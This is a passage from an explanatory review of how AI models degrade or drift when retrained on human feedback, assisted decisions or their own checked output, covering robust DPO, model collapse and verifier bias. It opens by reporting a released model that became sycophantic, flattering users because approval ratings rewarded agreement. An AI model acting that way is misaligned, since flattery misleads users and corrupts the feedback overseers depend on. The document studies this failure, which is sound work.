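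The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared it with the old one on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results were positive, as one would expect if users like being agreed with. Other automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the new version anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

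The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Such a quick discovery may be unusual, because an absurdly flattering reply is much easier to spot than a wrong dosage in a fluent medical note. The case also involved no loss of skill, since users may have preferred agreeable answers all along. It is evidence that a shared preference can get through training and testing when both rely on similar approval data.

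### What noise-tolerant training can repair

Researchers have proposed several ways to train on unreliable preference data. Most of them modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the main model on ranked pairs without a separate reward model. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate the loss, the quantity that training reduces, for the choice as recorded (L) and for the opposite choice (L′). Their robust DPO then uses

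[(1 − r)L − rL′]/(1 − 2r)

The L′ terms cancel when averaged over random label flips, leaving the loss that clean labels would have given. This works only to the extent that mistakes occur at rate r regardless of the answers' content.

Luo and colleagues instead give each comparison its own weight. The weight stays at 1 if the label matches the ranking of the model in training or conflicts with it only mildly. It falls if the conflict is strong, and at a weight of 0, training treats the choice as reversed. They used this method, RW-DPO, to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons, some of which they had reversed at random. Another AI model then compared its responses with those of a model trained with standard DPO on clean labels. A win rate of 50% means the two models' responses were equally good.

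| Training method | Win rate with 10% flips | Win rate with 20% flips | Win rate with 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Robust DPO, given the true flip rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO, another recent method that corrects individual comparisons, did about as well as RW-DPO. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports less encouraging results for a different set of methods on safety data. Every method got worse as the share of random flips rose to 30%, though the robust ones declined more slowly.

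Both of these experiments reversed labels at random, so they provide little evidence about correlated error. Luo and colleagues also ran simulations in which label reversals depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The angle between the learned direction and the true one was 0.591 with standard training, 0.566 with RW-DPO, the best of the methods they tested, and 0.153 with the true labels. RW-DPO therefore removed only about 6% of the error added by the reversed labels.

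RW-DPO finds suspicious labels by comparing them with what the model has already learned, which correlated errors have already distorted. Luo and colleagues note that when such errors flip labels and pull the first round of training in a wrong direction, RW-DPO stays close to that direction. In a workplace where most reviewers have come to share the model's mistake, the method would probably flag the labels of the few who still correct it.

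Defences against deliberate sabotage do not solve this problem either. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who reverses labels to steer the model toward a chosen behaviour. Its method removes or down-weights the K comparisons that most influence training, and its guarantees cover attacks with at most K flips. That suits a limited number of planted labels, but a whole workforce with the same blind spot could produce far more wrong labels, and removing enough comparisons to cover them would also discard much good data.

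A more promising approach lets the estimated chance of a mistake vary between comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) does this, and where the estimate exceeds 50%, training can push the model toward the answer the reviewer rejected. In the earlier example, an accurate estimate of a 70% chance of a mistake would let the method restore the right ranking. But that estimate cannot come from the records of reviewers' choices alone. Reviewers who choose an answer 70% of the time because it is better leave the same records as reviewers who choose it 70% of the time because it fools them. A training method that uses only those records must treat both cases alike, whatever its formula.

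## Where does a model settle when trained on decisions it influenced?

A developer who keeps retraining a model on its users' decisions may see its performance rise or fall over several versions and then level off. Where it levels off depends on how well people decide with each version's help. Sühr and colleagues, who use the example of a diagnostic company that trains on assisted diagnoses, graphed this relationship and estimated part of it in an experiment.

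### The assisted-decision curve

In Sühr and colleagues' theory, each new model learns only from the latest round of assisted decisions. They assume that it learns perfectly, so its answers are exactly as close to the true answers as the decisions it copies are. The company cannot see these true answers.

The graph plots the quality of the model along the bottom and the quality of people's assisted decisions up the side. Sühr and colleagues call the curve the collaborative characteristic function. The two qualities are equal on the 45-degree line. People improve on the model's answers where the curve lies above that line, so the next model is better, and make them worse where it lies below, so the next model is worse. The stable points are where the curve meets the line.

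Suppose assisted decisions score 40 points plus half the model's score, out of 100. The table tracks two companies whose users' decisions fit this formula.

| Round | Model, first company | Assisted decisions | Model, second company | Assisted decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 85 |
| 2 | 70 | 75 | 85 | 82.5 |
| 3 | 75 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 81.3 |
| 4 | 77.5 | 78.8 | 81.3 | 80.6 |

The first company starts with a poor model. People correct many of its mistakes and score 70, the next model copies their decisions, and people improve on that one too. The second company starts with a very good model, perhaps bought from a supplier with better data. Its users replace some good answers with worse ones, and each new model learns the replacements. Both companies end up at 80, the only score at which people neither improve nor worsen the model's answers overall.

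Sühr and colleagues prove that quality never drops from one version to the next if the curve never falls below the 45-degree line, and never improves if the curve never rises above it. Either way, the process reaches a stable point. A continuous curve that crosses the line several times has several stable points, and the quality of the first model determines which one the company reaches. Without independent ground truth, the company can't tell whether it has reached a good one.

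*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) describes an extreme case in which people use a model's predictions heavily and follow them closely. The gap between the predictions and the outcomes later recorded can then shrink toward zero. For example, if buyers pay whatever a house-price model recommends, the sale prices will match its predictions and make it seem accurate.

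Real training is never perfect, so the new model may fall short of the decisions it learns from. Some of the improvement people made is then lost, and if enough is lost, an improving path becomes a deteriorating one. The new model can also turn out better than those decisions, because random mistakes largely cancel out in training. Sühr and colleagues represent both cases by tilting the 45-degree line.

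The graph also reduces a model to one number, its quality. Two models of equal quality can make different mistakes, and people may catch one model's mistakes more easily than the other's. In the broader theory of performative prediction, a single stable model may not exist when predictions strongly change the data (*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, 2026). A company could therefore see quality level off while the model's specific mistakes keep changing.

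### The knapsack experiment

To draw a real curve, Sühr and colleagues needed a task that people find hard but whose right answers are known. They chose the knapsack problem. Participants picked from 18 items, each with a weight and a value, to pack as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. A computer can find the best solution exactly, and a participant's score was the value they packed as a percentage of the best possible value.

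The study recruited 1,408 people in the UK through the research site Prolific and analysed the results of 1,289. Each person had three minutes for each of ten problems. Some worked alone, and others saw suggestions from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from about 72% to 92%.

People who worked alone scored 90.9%, and those who saw the worst model's suggestions scored 89.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw the best model's suggestions scored 92.6%. A 20-point improvement in the model raised people's scores by only about 3 points, mainly because they did well even with poor suggestions.

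People improved on the best model's suggestions by about half a point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sühr and colleagues therefore put the stable point at about 92%. On this curve, a company could start with a model much worse than its staff and still end up with slightly better results than they achieve alone.

The stable point depends on how one measures quality. Sühr and colleagues also measured quality by counting only perfect solutions, which people working alone found about 20% of the time. By that measure, people improved substantially on all six models, and the curve did not meet the 45-degree line anywhere in the range tested.

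The screen showed participants the value of both their own solution and the model's, yet they sometimes submitted their own when it was worth less. They lost more value this way as the models improved, because a solution that departed from a good suggestion was more likely to be worse. Always submitting the more valuable solution would have raised the curve and its stable point. Few reviewers can make this comparison, since a medical note, for example, doesn't come with a score.

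Bonuses made no detectable difference to scores. Groups offered 2p, 10p or 20p for each percentage point above 70% had scores between 88.6% and 90%, compared with 89.7% for a group offered no bonus. All the groups worked without a model's help, so it is unknown whether bonuses would make people check a model's suggestions more carefully. Participants also earned more than the minimum wage on average, and a different payment scheme might have had more effect.

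The experiment estimates the curve but doesn't show a company moving along it, because Sühr and colleagues never gave people a model retrained on participants' answers. They trained all six models on optimal solutions, so the models' mistakes may differ from those of a model that has learned from people. They later checked that models trained on participants' answers covered a similar range of scores, but people might still react differently to those models. The straight lines joining the curve's six measured points are also a guess.

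### How retraining multiplies a loss of skill

The theory holds people's skill constant, but the knapsack figures allow a rough calculation of what a decline would do. A straight line through the results for the worst and best models rises 3.2 points over a 20.3-point range of model quality, a slope of about 0.16. Extended slightly, it meets the 45-degree line near 92.7%, which is the stable point. If people then lost skill and their assisted decisions became 5 points worse at every level of model quality, the stable point would fall by about 5.9 points, to about 86.8%.

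The extra loss comes from retraining. With the old model, people now score 87.7% instead of 92.7%. The next model copies those decisions, and its poorer suggestions lower people's score by another 0.8 points. The model after that lowers it by a further 0.1 points.

The slope measures how much of a change in the model's quality carries over into people's decisions. If the slope is s, an initial loss of one point grows to 1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s) points. The table applies this to a 5-point drop.

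| Slope | Loss in round 1 | Loss by round 2 | Loss by round 5 | Eventual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 16.8 | 25 |

At a slope of 0.8, the eventual loss is five times the initial one. A given drop in the quality of people's assisted decisions leads to a larger eventual loss when they follow the model more closely.

People who follow the model closely may lose a lot of skill before their assisted decisions show it. If the score of an assisted decision is 80% the model's score and 20% what the person would score alone, a 5-point drop in unaided skill lowers assisted decisions by only 1 point in the first round. Retraining eventually increases that loss to 5 points, so a test of assisted work in the first round would reveal only a fifth of it.

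All these losses occur only if people replace some good answers with worse ones, as the knapsack participants did. If reviewers miss errors but never spoil a correct output, the curve stays on or above the 45-degree line. The calculation also assumes that the curve is straight. If it bends, a loss of skill can remove a stable point, which is how tipping thresholds arise.

### When some labels come straight from the model

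In this theory, a person makes every decision in the training data. Real datasets often also contain outputs that nobody checked. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) considers a model that tags photos. Some people tag their own photos and others accept the model's tags, and the developer later collects both kinds of photos from the internet. Each round adds m examples newly labeled by people and k examples labeled by the model to the existing data.

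Their main example is a set of photos of women who work in healthcare that don't show whether each is a doctor or a nurse. Two-thirds of the human labels say "nurse". A model trained to be right as often as possible labels every photo "nurse" and is right two-thirds of the time. When its labels join the training data, the share of "nurse" labels grows. A model that labelled a random two-thirds of the photos "nurse" would be right only five-ninths of the time, but its labels would keep that share at two-thirds.

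Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if it produces models whose outputs are about as biased as the data they learned from. The bias can be any measurable tendency, such as the share of photos labelled "nurse", and δ is the largest average difference the method allows between outputs and data. They prove that, however many rounds of retraining follow, the expected bias stays within

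δ × (m + k)/m

of the bias in the original human labels, provided that more data doesn't make calibration worse. If the model labels half the new examples, the limit is 2δ, and if it labels 80% of them, the limit is 5δ.

If the model labels a share s of the new examples, Taori and Hashimoto's upper limit is δ/(1 − s). The multiplier 1/(1 − s) is the same as in the skill calculation, with s in place of the slope, because in both cases each round passes on part of the previous round's error. The skill formula, however, gives the size of the loss itself rather than an upper limit.

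Researchers tested the theory by repeatedly retraining models. In one experiment, half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share that the model labelled as dogs had risen by 0.8% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3% when it supplied half. The model also became more accurate overall because its training data had grown tenfold, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have seen steady progress.

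The second experiment used photos of activities such as cooking, from categories in which about 70% of the people had the label "female". The first model already applied that label 90% of the time, a calibration error of about 20 points. With an error that large, even the smaller limit of 2δ allows the share labeled "female" to reach 100%, so the guarantee is useless here. After 16 rounds, the share was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. In categories where most people had the label "male", the bias toward "male" grew.

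A third experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, to complete sentences. When the model picked words at random according to their probabilities, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable text, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7. That exceeded the predicted limit, which Taori and Hashimoto attribute to the search method having no calibration guarantee.

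Their limit depends on new human labels that the model has not influenced. If every reviewer sees the model's draft first, there may be no such labels, in which case m is zero and the formula gives no limit. However, nobody corrects the model's labels in these experiments, and reviewers who fix even some of its errors would slow the drift.

Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, study a classifier that decides, for example, which students a college admits. Applicants adjust to the latest version, and the developer retrains the classifier mostly on its own decisions. It accepts a larger share of applicants each round. If the ratio of human labels to model labels is below some threshold, it eventually accepts everyone. In their experiments, five human labels for every 100 from the model were often too few to prevent this.

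### People who learn a model's bias

The nurse example also helps explain an experiment in which a model's bias spread back to people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people gave that answer 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on the 5,000 judgements, and it called 65% of new sets more sad.

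The researchers retrained the network on other labels to find out why it exaggerated the bias. The last two columns show how far the share of "more sad" answers exceeded 50%.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Excess in the labels | Excess in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct labels with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
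| People's judgements | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels with a slight bias | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

When labels are so unreliable that the faces barely help predict them, the safest guess is the more common label. With random labels, the network gave that answer every time. Random mistakes turned a small shared bias into a large one here, although on their own they largely cancel out. Tired reviewers who make more random mistakes could therefore do more damage than one would expect from the number of extra labels needed to offset those mistakes.

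Fifty new people then worked with the network trained on people's judgements. At first they worked alone, and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they changed their own about a third of the time.

More importantly, an average of 56.3% of their initial answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that set, were "more sad", and this reached 61.4% in the last 50 sets. People could not have copied an answer they had not yet seen, so they had absorbed the network's bias into their own judgement. Hiding the AI's suggestion until the reviewer has decided prevents direct copying, but here it did not stop people from absorbing the bias.

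The same procedure with people in place of the network produced no detectable increase. When Glickman and Sharot used the network but told participants that its answers came from another person, the share rose to 55.3% in the last block. The network's stronger bias and participants' belief that it was an AI both seem to have contributed.

People can also learn from an accurate model. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving right, and gave each estimate before seeing an algorithm's. Fifty people worked with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, and their own estimates became about 5 points too high. Another 50 worked with an algorithm that was always correct, and their average error fell by about 3.6 points. Working with a good AI can therefore raise the assisted-decision curve over time.

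In one version of the experiment, 120 people used accurate, biased and noisy algorithms in turn. The accurate and biased algorithms changed their estimates by similar amounts, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. Its pictures of financial managers showed White men 85% of the time. Participants chose a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing these pictures and in 38% afterwards. A comparison group who saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

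In the experiment with faces, the first group had a bias of 3 points, the network trained on their judgements had a bias of 15, and the second group, who worked with that network, had a bias of 6. If a second network exaggerated those 6 points as the first had exaggerated 3, the bias would keep growing. But Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network or test whether people kept the bias after they stopped working with the AI. The participants were paid volunteers making very quick judgements, and an experienced reviewer with more time may be harder to influence.

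### Experiments with several rounds

To test the whole loop, researchers would have to retrain a model on assisted decisions, give it back to people, and repeat this several times on a task with known answers. Most studies of people working with AI are much shorter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examines 370 measured effects from earlier experiments. Of these, 332 came from studies with a single session, and 272 from tasks that gave participants no feedback as they worked. Such studies can estimate one point on the assisted-decision curve, but not how the curve moves as people gain or lose skill.

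Some later experiments follow several rounds. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), successive groups of people solve a puzzle, and each later group learns from demonstrators in the previous one. Some chains begin with AI demonstrators, to test whether people adopt a counterintuitive strategy from an AI and pass it on. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) uses similar chains to pass a piece of writing between people and AI agents, varying which does each part of the work. These designs can track whether an AI's influence lasts or fades, but passing work along a chain is different from retraining a model on it.

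*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) studies a situation closer to a reviewer's. Participants correct a system over three rounds, and some are told that it will update between rounds based on their feedback. After each round, they rate how accurate they think the system is. These ratings show whether participants believe the system is improving, which may affect how carefully they check it, but plotting a curve like the one in the knapsack study would require measuring the actual quality of their decisions.

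Cost is one obstacle to a full test. Sühr and colleagues considered training each model on the answers people had given while using the previous one, but every new model would have required another user study. Their budget was limited, so they tested six models at once instead.

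## Can checking stop a model degrading on its own output?

A model usually gets worse when it is retrained on its own unchecked output. Researchers have tested this many times because it needs no user study. A verifier (any person, program or model that accepts or rejects generated data before training) can prevent the decline. But repeated retraining then moves the model toward the verifier's judgments, which may be wrong.

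### Training on unchecked output

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They had it write a continuation of every passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about church architecture, while the ninth generation wrote a nonsensical list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was only minor in runs where each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original text.

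A model trained on its own output loses rare material first. Suppose one output in 1,000 mentions an unusual disease. A training set of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no mention of it. If it contains none, a model that reproduces its training data exactly will never mention the disease again. Real models also add errors, but Shumailov and colleagues show that even a model without them eventually produces only one thing if each generation trains only on the previous generation's output.

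Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that most such experiments throw away the earlier data. They trained small language models on simple children's stories. When each round's output replaced the previous data, the error on unseen stories rose with each round. When they instead added the output to all the earlier data, including the original stories, the error stayed level or fell. Models trained on equally large sets of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger dataset does not explain the difference. An image model trained on faces still declined slowly when the earlier data was kept, and it stopped producing details such as glasses.

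For linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs, they calculated how the error grows. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of random error. With accumulation, round i supplies 1/i of the data, so it adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives approximate errors as multiples of the first model's.

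| Round | Latest output only | Generated data only, in growing amounts | Original data and all output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that accumulation is closer to how developers build large models. Training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and presumably contained both human and machine text. Accumulation reasonably describes models trained on the internet, but a company that updates a product on its latest few weeks of reviewed cases may be closer to replacement. Its starting model will have learned from human text, but so had OPT-125m, the model from which Shumailov and colleagues started every generation.

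Developers also usually filter a model's output before training on it, using anything from grammar checkers to human annotators (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*). Some use a stronger model's output instead of the model's own. Orca, for example, is a language model trained on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026, *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*). The collapse experiments therefore show a worst case.

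Accumulation limits the damage but doesn't improve the model. In the regression, the error never falls below that of the first model, because the generated data add no information that the first model lacked.

### What a yes or no adds

A model can often produce a right answer but fail to select it from among its other answers. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task with exact answers. The model's first answer was right, meaning within 1% of the truth, for 20% of problems. When it produced 50 candidates for each problem, at least one was right for 60% of problems, but the candidate it rated highest was right for only 19%. A verifier that accepts or rejects each candidate provides the missing information about which one to keep.

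The verifier can make mistakes and still be useful. Feng and colleagues study a task with two possible labels, where the model gets a share p of the labels wrong. The verifier keeps a right label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. They prove that, with unlimited data, a new model trained on the kept labels becomes perfectly accurate if

p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and gets everything wrong if p is above that value. The condition is the same as pψ < (1 − p)φ, which means that more right labels than wrong ones get through. The transition is sharp because, with unlimited data, even a tiny majority settles what the model learns.

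If reviewers never reject a right label, φ is 1 and ψ is one minus their catch rate. With a catch rate of 80%, the new model learns the task perfectly if fewer than 83% of the old model's labels are wrong. The limit falls to 63% with a catch rate of 40%, and to 50% with no checking.

Yi and colleagues note that the theorem behind those generous-looking limits treats the model's errors as random noise in the labels. Real errors tend to cluster in certain kinds of case, so right labels need to outnumber wrong ones within each kind. Suppose the model is wrong on 60 of 100 difficult cases. If reviewers catch half of those errors, 40 right labels and 30 wrong ones get through, and the next model learns the right answer. If they catch only a fifth, the 48 wrong labels that get through outnumber the 40 right ones, and the next model learns the wrong answer.

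Feng and colleagues then tested imperfect checking on the eigenvalue task. Training on 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times as many examples as the first model had learned from, produced a worse model than the first. Training only on answers within 1% of the truth nearly doubled accuracy. They also simulated verifiers between these extremes, which kept every right answer and a random share of the wrong ones. The new model began to beat the first when the verifier let through roughly 54% of the wrong answers, which left about two-thirds of the training data wrong.

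That is better than the formula implies. When 80% of answers are wrong, the verifier should have to stop at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. The difference is probably because numerical errors can go in many directions and partly cancel out, whereas a label with two options can be wrong in only one way.

Being good at a task does not guarantee being good at checking it. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues trained Llama-2 to summarise news articles, had it summarise many more, and trained new models on selected summaries. Selecting the summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones worked best. Training on just the top eighth by this measure gave a better model than training on the entire human-written set. Selection by Llama-3, which writes better summaries than Llama-2, worked about as well as random selection. Llama-2's own selection did better, apparently because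 it favoured summaries that were easy to learn from. A verifier needs to be able to separate the good outputs of the particular model it checks from the bad ones.

### How a model acquires the verifier's belief

Feng and colleagues considered a single round of training. Yi and colleagues ask what happens after many rounds if the verifier always judges by the same, slightly mistaken belief. In their regression, the verifier has its own idea θc of the correct weights. It accepts an example with inputs x and outcome y if

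|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

where r sets how strict it is, ‖x‖ is the size of the inputs, and σc allows for ordinary noise. The verifier never reveals θc. It only answers yes or no, and the next model trains on the accepted examples alone.

The simplest case involves estimating an average. The model generates values around its current estimate, the verifier accepts those within a fixed range, and the average of the accepted values becomes the new estimate. Suppose the true average is 100 and individual values have a standard deviation of 10. The first estimate, from a little real data, is 97. The verifier believes the average is 104. Applying the formulas of Yi and colleagues, with unlimited generated values, gives these estimates:

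| Round | Accepts within 5 of 104 | Accepts within 15 of 104 | Accepts within 25 of 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| 1 | 103.4 | 100.3 | 97.8 |
| 2 | 104.0 | 102.0 | 98.5 |
| 5 | 104.0 | 103.7 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 104.0 | 104.0 | 101.6 |
| Eventually | 104.0 | 104.0 | 104.0 |

With the middle verifier, one round almost removes the error. Later rounds bring it back, and the final estimate is further from the truth than the first. A developer who tested only the first round would conclude that the checking worked very well.

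The estimate moves because the filter cuts unevenly. While the estimate is below 104, the accepted range excludes more low values than high ones, which raises the average of what remains. The estimate stops moving only when it reaches the verifier's belief, 104, because the filter then removes equal amounts from both sides, however wide the accepted range is. A stricter verifier removes more values in each round, so the model gets there sooner.

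The early gain occurs when filtering removes more error than it adds. Filtering reduces variance, the random error in an estimate made from real data, by pulling every possible starting estimate toward the same value. That value is wrong, so filtering also adds bias. The net effect depends on how much real data the model started with. An average of 11 real values has an expected squared error of about 9, and one round with the middle verifier lowers it to about 6. An average of 100 values has an expected squared error of 1, and the same verifier raises it to about 3.6.

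Yi and colleagues prove that the full regression behaves the same way. If the number of accepted examples grows each round, the model's weights converge to θc. They converge to the truth only if the verifier's belief is exactly right, and even with a perfect verifier, this takes several rounds.

A verifier does more harm if it notices errors in only one direction. Yi and colleagues prove that if it rejects values that are too high but accepts any low value, the estimate eventually falls below every limit. Reviewers who reliably object to missing details but never to unnecessary ones might similarly push a note-writing model toward ever longer notes, at least until the length became a problem.

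### Tests on handwritten digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 real images of handwritten digits. In each round it drew new digits, and a verifier kept the most realistic-looking 10% of each digit. The verifier was a program trained on all 60,000 real images in the collection to tell real digits from generated ones. The researchers measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones; lower is better. After 40 rounds the best FID was 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without checking, the images degraded severely.

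The verifier had been trained on 120 times as many real images as the generator, so its checks could provide a lot of information the generator lacked. Verifiers trained on fewer images gave smaller gains, and with the weakest verifiers, quality levelled off early or fell. When the generator started from all 60,000 images, checking no longer improved it but still prevented collapse.

A second measure, a loss, tracked how well the generator accounted for real digits it had not seen. In runs of 50 rounds, this loss improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, ending at about 111, compared with 92 for a generator trained on all the real images. FID kept improving in the later rounds because it was the measure closest to what the verifier selected for, which was sharp, clean digits.

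The language test used SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, to summarise news articles over 15 rounds. A program kept the eighth of the summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while without filtering they stayed near the starting level and didn't collapse. The experiment supports the claim about early gains, but it doesn't test whether a biased verifier would pass its errors on to a language model, because the program judged each summary against a human-written one and had no bias of its own to pass on.

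### How strict, and how many examples?

In the example of the average, strictness did not affect the final estimate because the supply of accepted values was unlimited. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analyzes linear regression when that supply is limited. In this analysis, the verifier knows the truth exactly and accepts any answer whose error is below a threshold.

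Even this verifier can be too strict. Developers often update only some of a model's weights to reduce computation, and the errors in the other weights then disturb the training. A tighter threshold makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them to average out that disturbance, so as the threshold tightens, the new model's error first falls and then rises.

The answers also need to vary. If the model always gives nearly the same answer to a question, a strict verifier mostly accepts answers to questions the model already handles well, and training on them changes little. Adding some randomness helps because some answers then land closer to the truth than the model's usual answer. When the verifier's threshold is well below the level of this randomness and the developer updates all the weights, each round shrinks the original error by at least a constant factor. With a looser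 threshold, the error can't shrink this fast.

The number of accepted examples also matters over many rounds. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Spend Wisely* that if a developer keeps this number the same in every round, there is at least a one-in-four chance that the model stays a fixed distance from the best achievable score, however long training continues. This is because each batch adds random error that later rounds never remove. Increasing the number each round solves this, and growing batches beat constant ones in experiments on image denoising and mathematical reasoning. Human reviewers would then have to check more examples every round, which could make their checking less careful.

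### Preferred outputs and lost variety

Reviewers often choose the output they like best instead of judging whether each one is right. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses repeated training on the outputs people prefer. According to Yi and colleagues' summary, the model converges on the outputs with the highest reward, so average reward reaches its maximum while variety collapses.

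A mild preference can have this effect. Suppose a model writes short and detailed replies equally often. Reviewers see two replies at a time, and when the two differ, they choose the detailed one 60% of the time. If the next model copies the chosen replies, 55% of its replies are detailed. If this repeats, the share reaches 74% after five rounds, 89% after ten and almost 99% after twenty. Short replies nearly vanish even though reviewers preferred them in 40% of direct comparisons.

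Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, observed this drift in a model that generates pictures of ten kinds of object. The selection favoured airplanes, and the model produced more and more of them over repeated retraining. Yi and colleagues had to guard against a similar drift in their digit experiment, so they kept the best 10% of each digit separately to prevent easily drawn digits from dominating.

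Checking can also remove the rare material that unchecked training loses by chance. Rare outputs vanish if reviewers like them slightly less or find them harder to approve. Each decision can be reasonable, so measuring reviewers' accuracy case by case would not reveal the loss.

### Is the verifier's quality a ceiling?

Together, these results suggest that checking can prevent collapse but that the model ends up no better than its verifier, so a model that starts out better will decline. In the example of the average, even a model that began at exactly 100 would end at 104. Sühr and colleagues' theory includes a similar case, in which a company buys a very good model and makes it worse by retraining it on staff decisions.

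The claim needs several qualifications outside the regression. First, a verifier's error rate does not determine how good the model can get. The simulated verifiers in the eigenvalue task accepted half of the wrong answers but still produced a better model, because they accepted them at random. Feng and colleagues also simulated a verifier with a systematic error, a slightly tilted dividing line between two classes. Models trained on its selections did best with about 10,000 examples and worse with more, because the extra data taught them the tilt more precisely. Reviewers' mistakes should likewise do more harm when they are shared than when they are scattered.

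The ceiling also depends on how well the verifier judges answers, and a verifier can be better at judging them than at producing them. Someone who couldn't write a program may still notice that its total is wrong. A model can therefore surpass its reviewers, as long as they can still recognise a better answer.

Accepting and rejecting can only select from the answers a model produces. For 40% of the eigenvalue problems, none of the 50 candidates was right, so even a perfect verifier would have had nothing to accept. Reviewers who rewrite a bad draft can supply an answer the model would never have produced, but theories of filtering don't account for this.

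Yi and colleagues assume in their convergence proof that each model trains only on the latest accepted examples. Data that the verifier has not influenced would pull the model back toward the truth, so it should settle somewhere between the truth and the verifier's belief, depending on how much of that data there is. Wei and Zhang found that a limited amount of real data was not enough when someone deliberately chose bad examples.

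The evidence for a ceiling is strongest in regression, where Yi and colleagues proved it, and fairly good for handwritten digits. For language models it remains a prediction. In both summarisation experiments, the filter that worked best had human-written answers to compare with. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Yi and colleagues used people as verifiers. Their verifiers stayed the same throughout, but people's preferences may shift with the model, a possibility that *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses. A direct test would retrain a language model for many rounds using a verifier with a known, consistent error, and measure whether the model acquires that error.

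## What if the checker learns from the model, or is an AI?

Yi and colleagues prove that a retrained model ends up with its verifier's belief, but their proof assumes that the verifier never changes. Reviewers who read a model's drafts every day may well change. The following invented example shows what happens when both the model and its reviewers change.

Let the truth be 0. The model stands at x and the verifier at v, so both numbers measure error. In each round the model moves a share a of the way to the verifier, and the verifier moves a share b of the way to the model:

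new x = x + a(v − x)

new v = v + b(x − v)

Multiply the first line by b and the second by a, then add them. The adjustments ab(v − x) and ab(x − v) cancel, so bx + av never changes. Each round also multiplies the gap between the two by 1 − a − b, which closes it as long as a + b lies between 0 and 2. They therefore meet at

(b·x₀ + a·v₀)/(a + b)

where x₀ and v₀ are their starting positions. The table uses x₀ = 5, v₀ = 1 and a = 0.5.

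| Round | Model, b = 0 | Verifier, b = 0 | Model, b = 0.1 | Verifier, b = 0.1 | Model, b = 0.5 | Verifier, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.40 | 3 | 3 |
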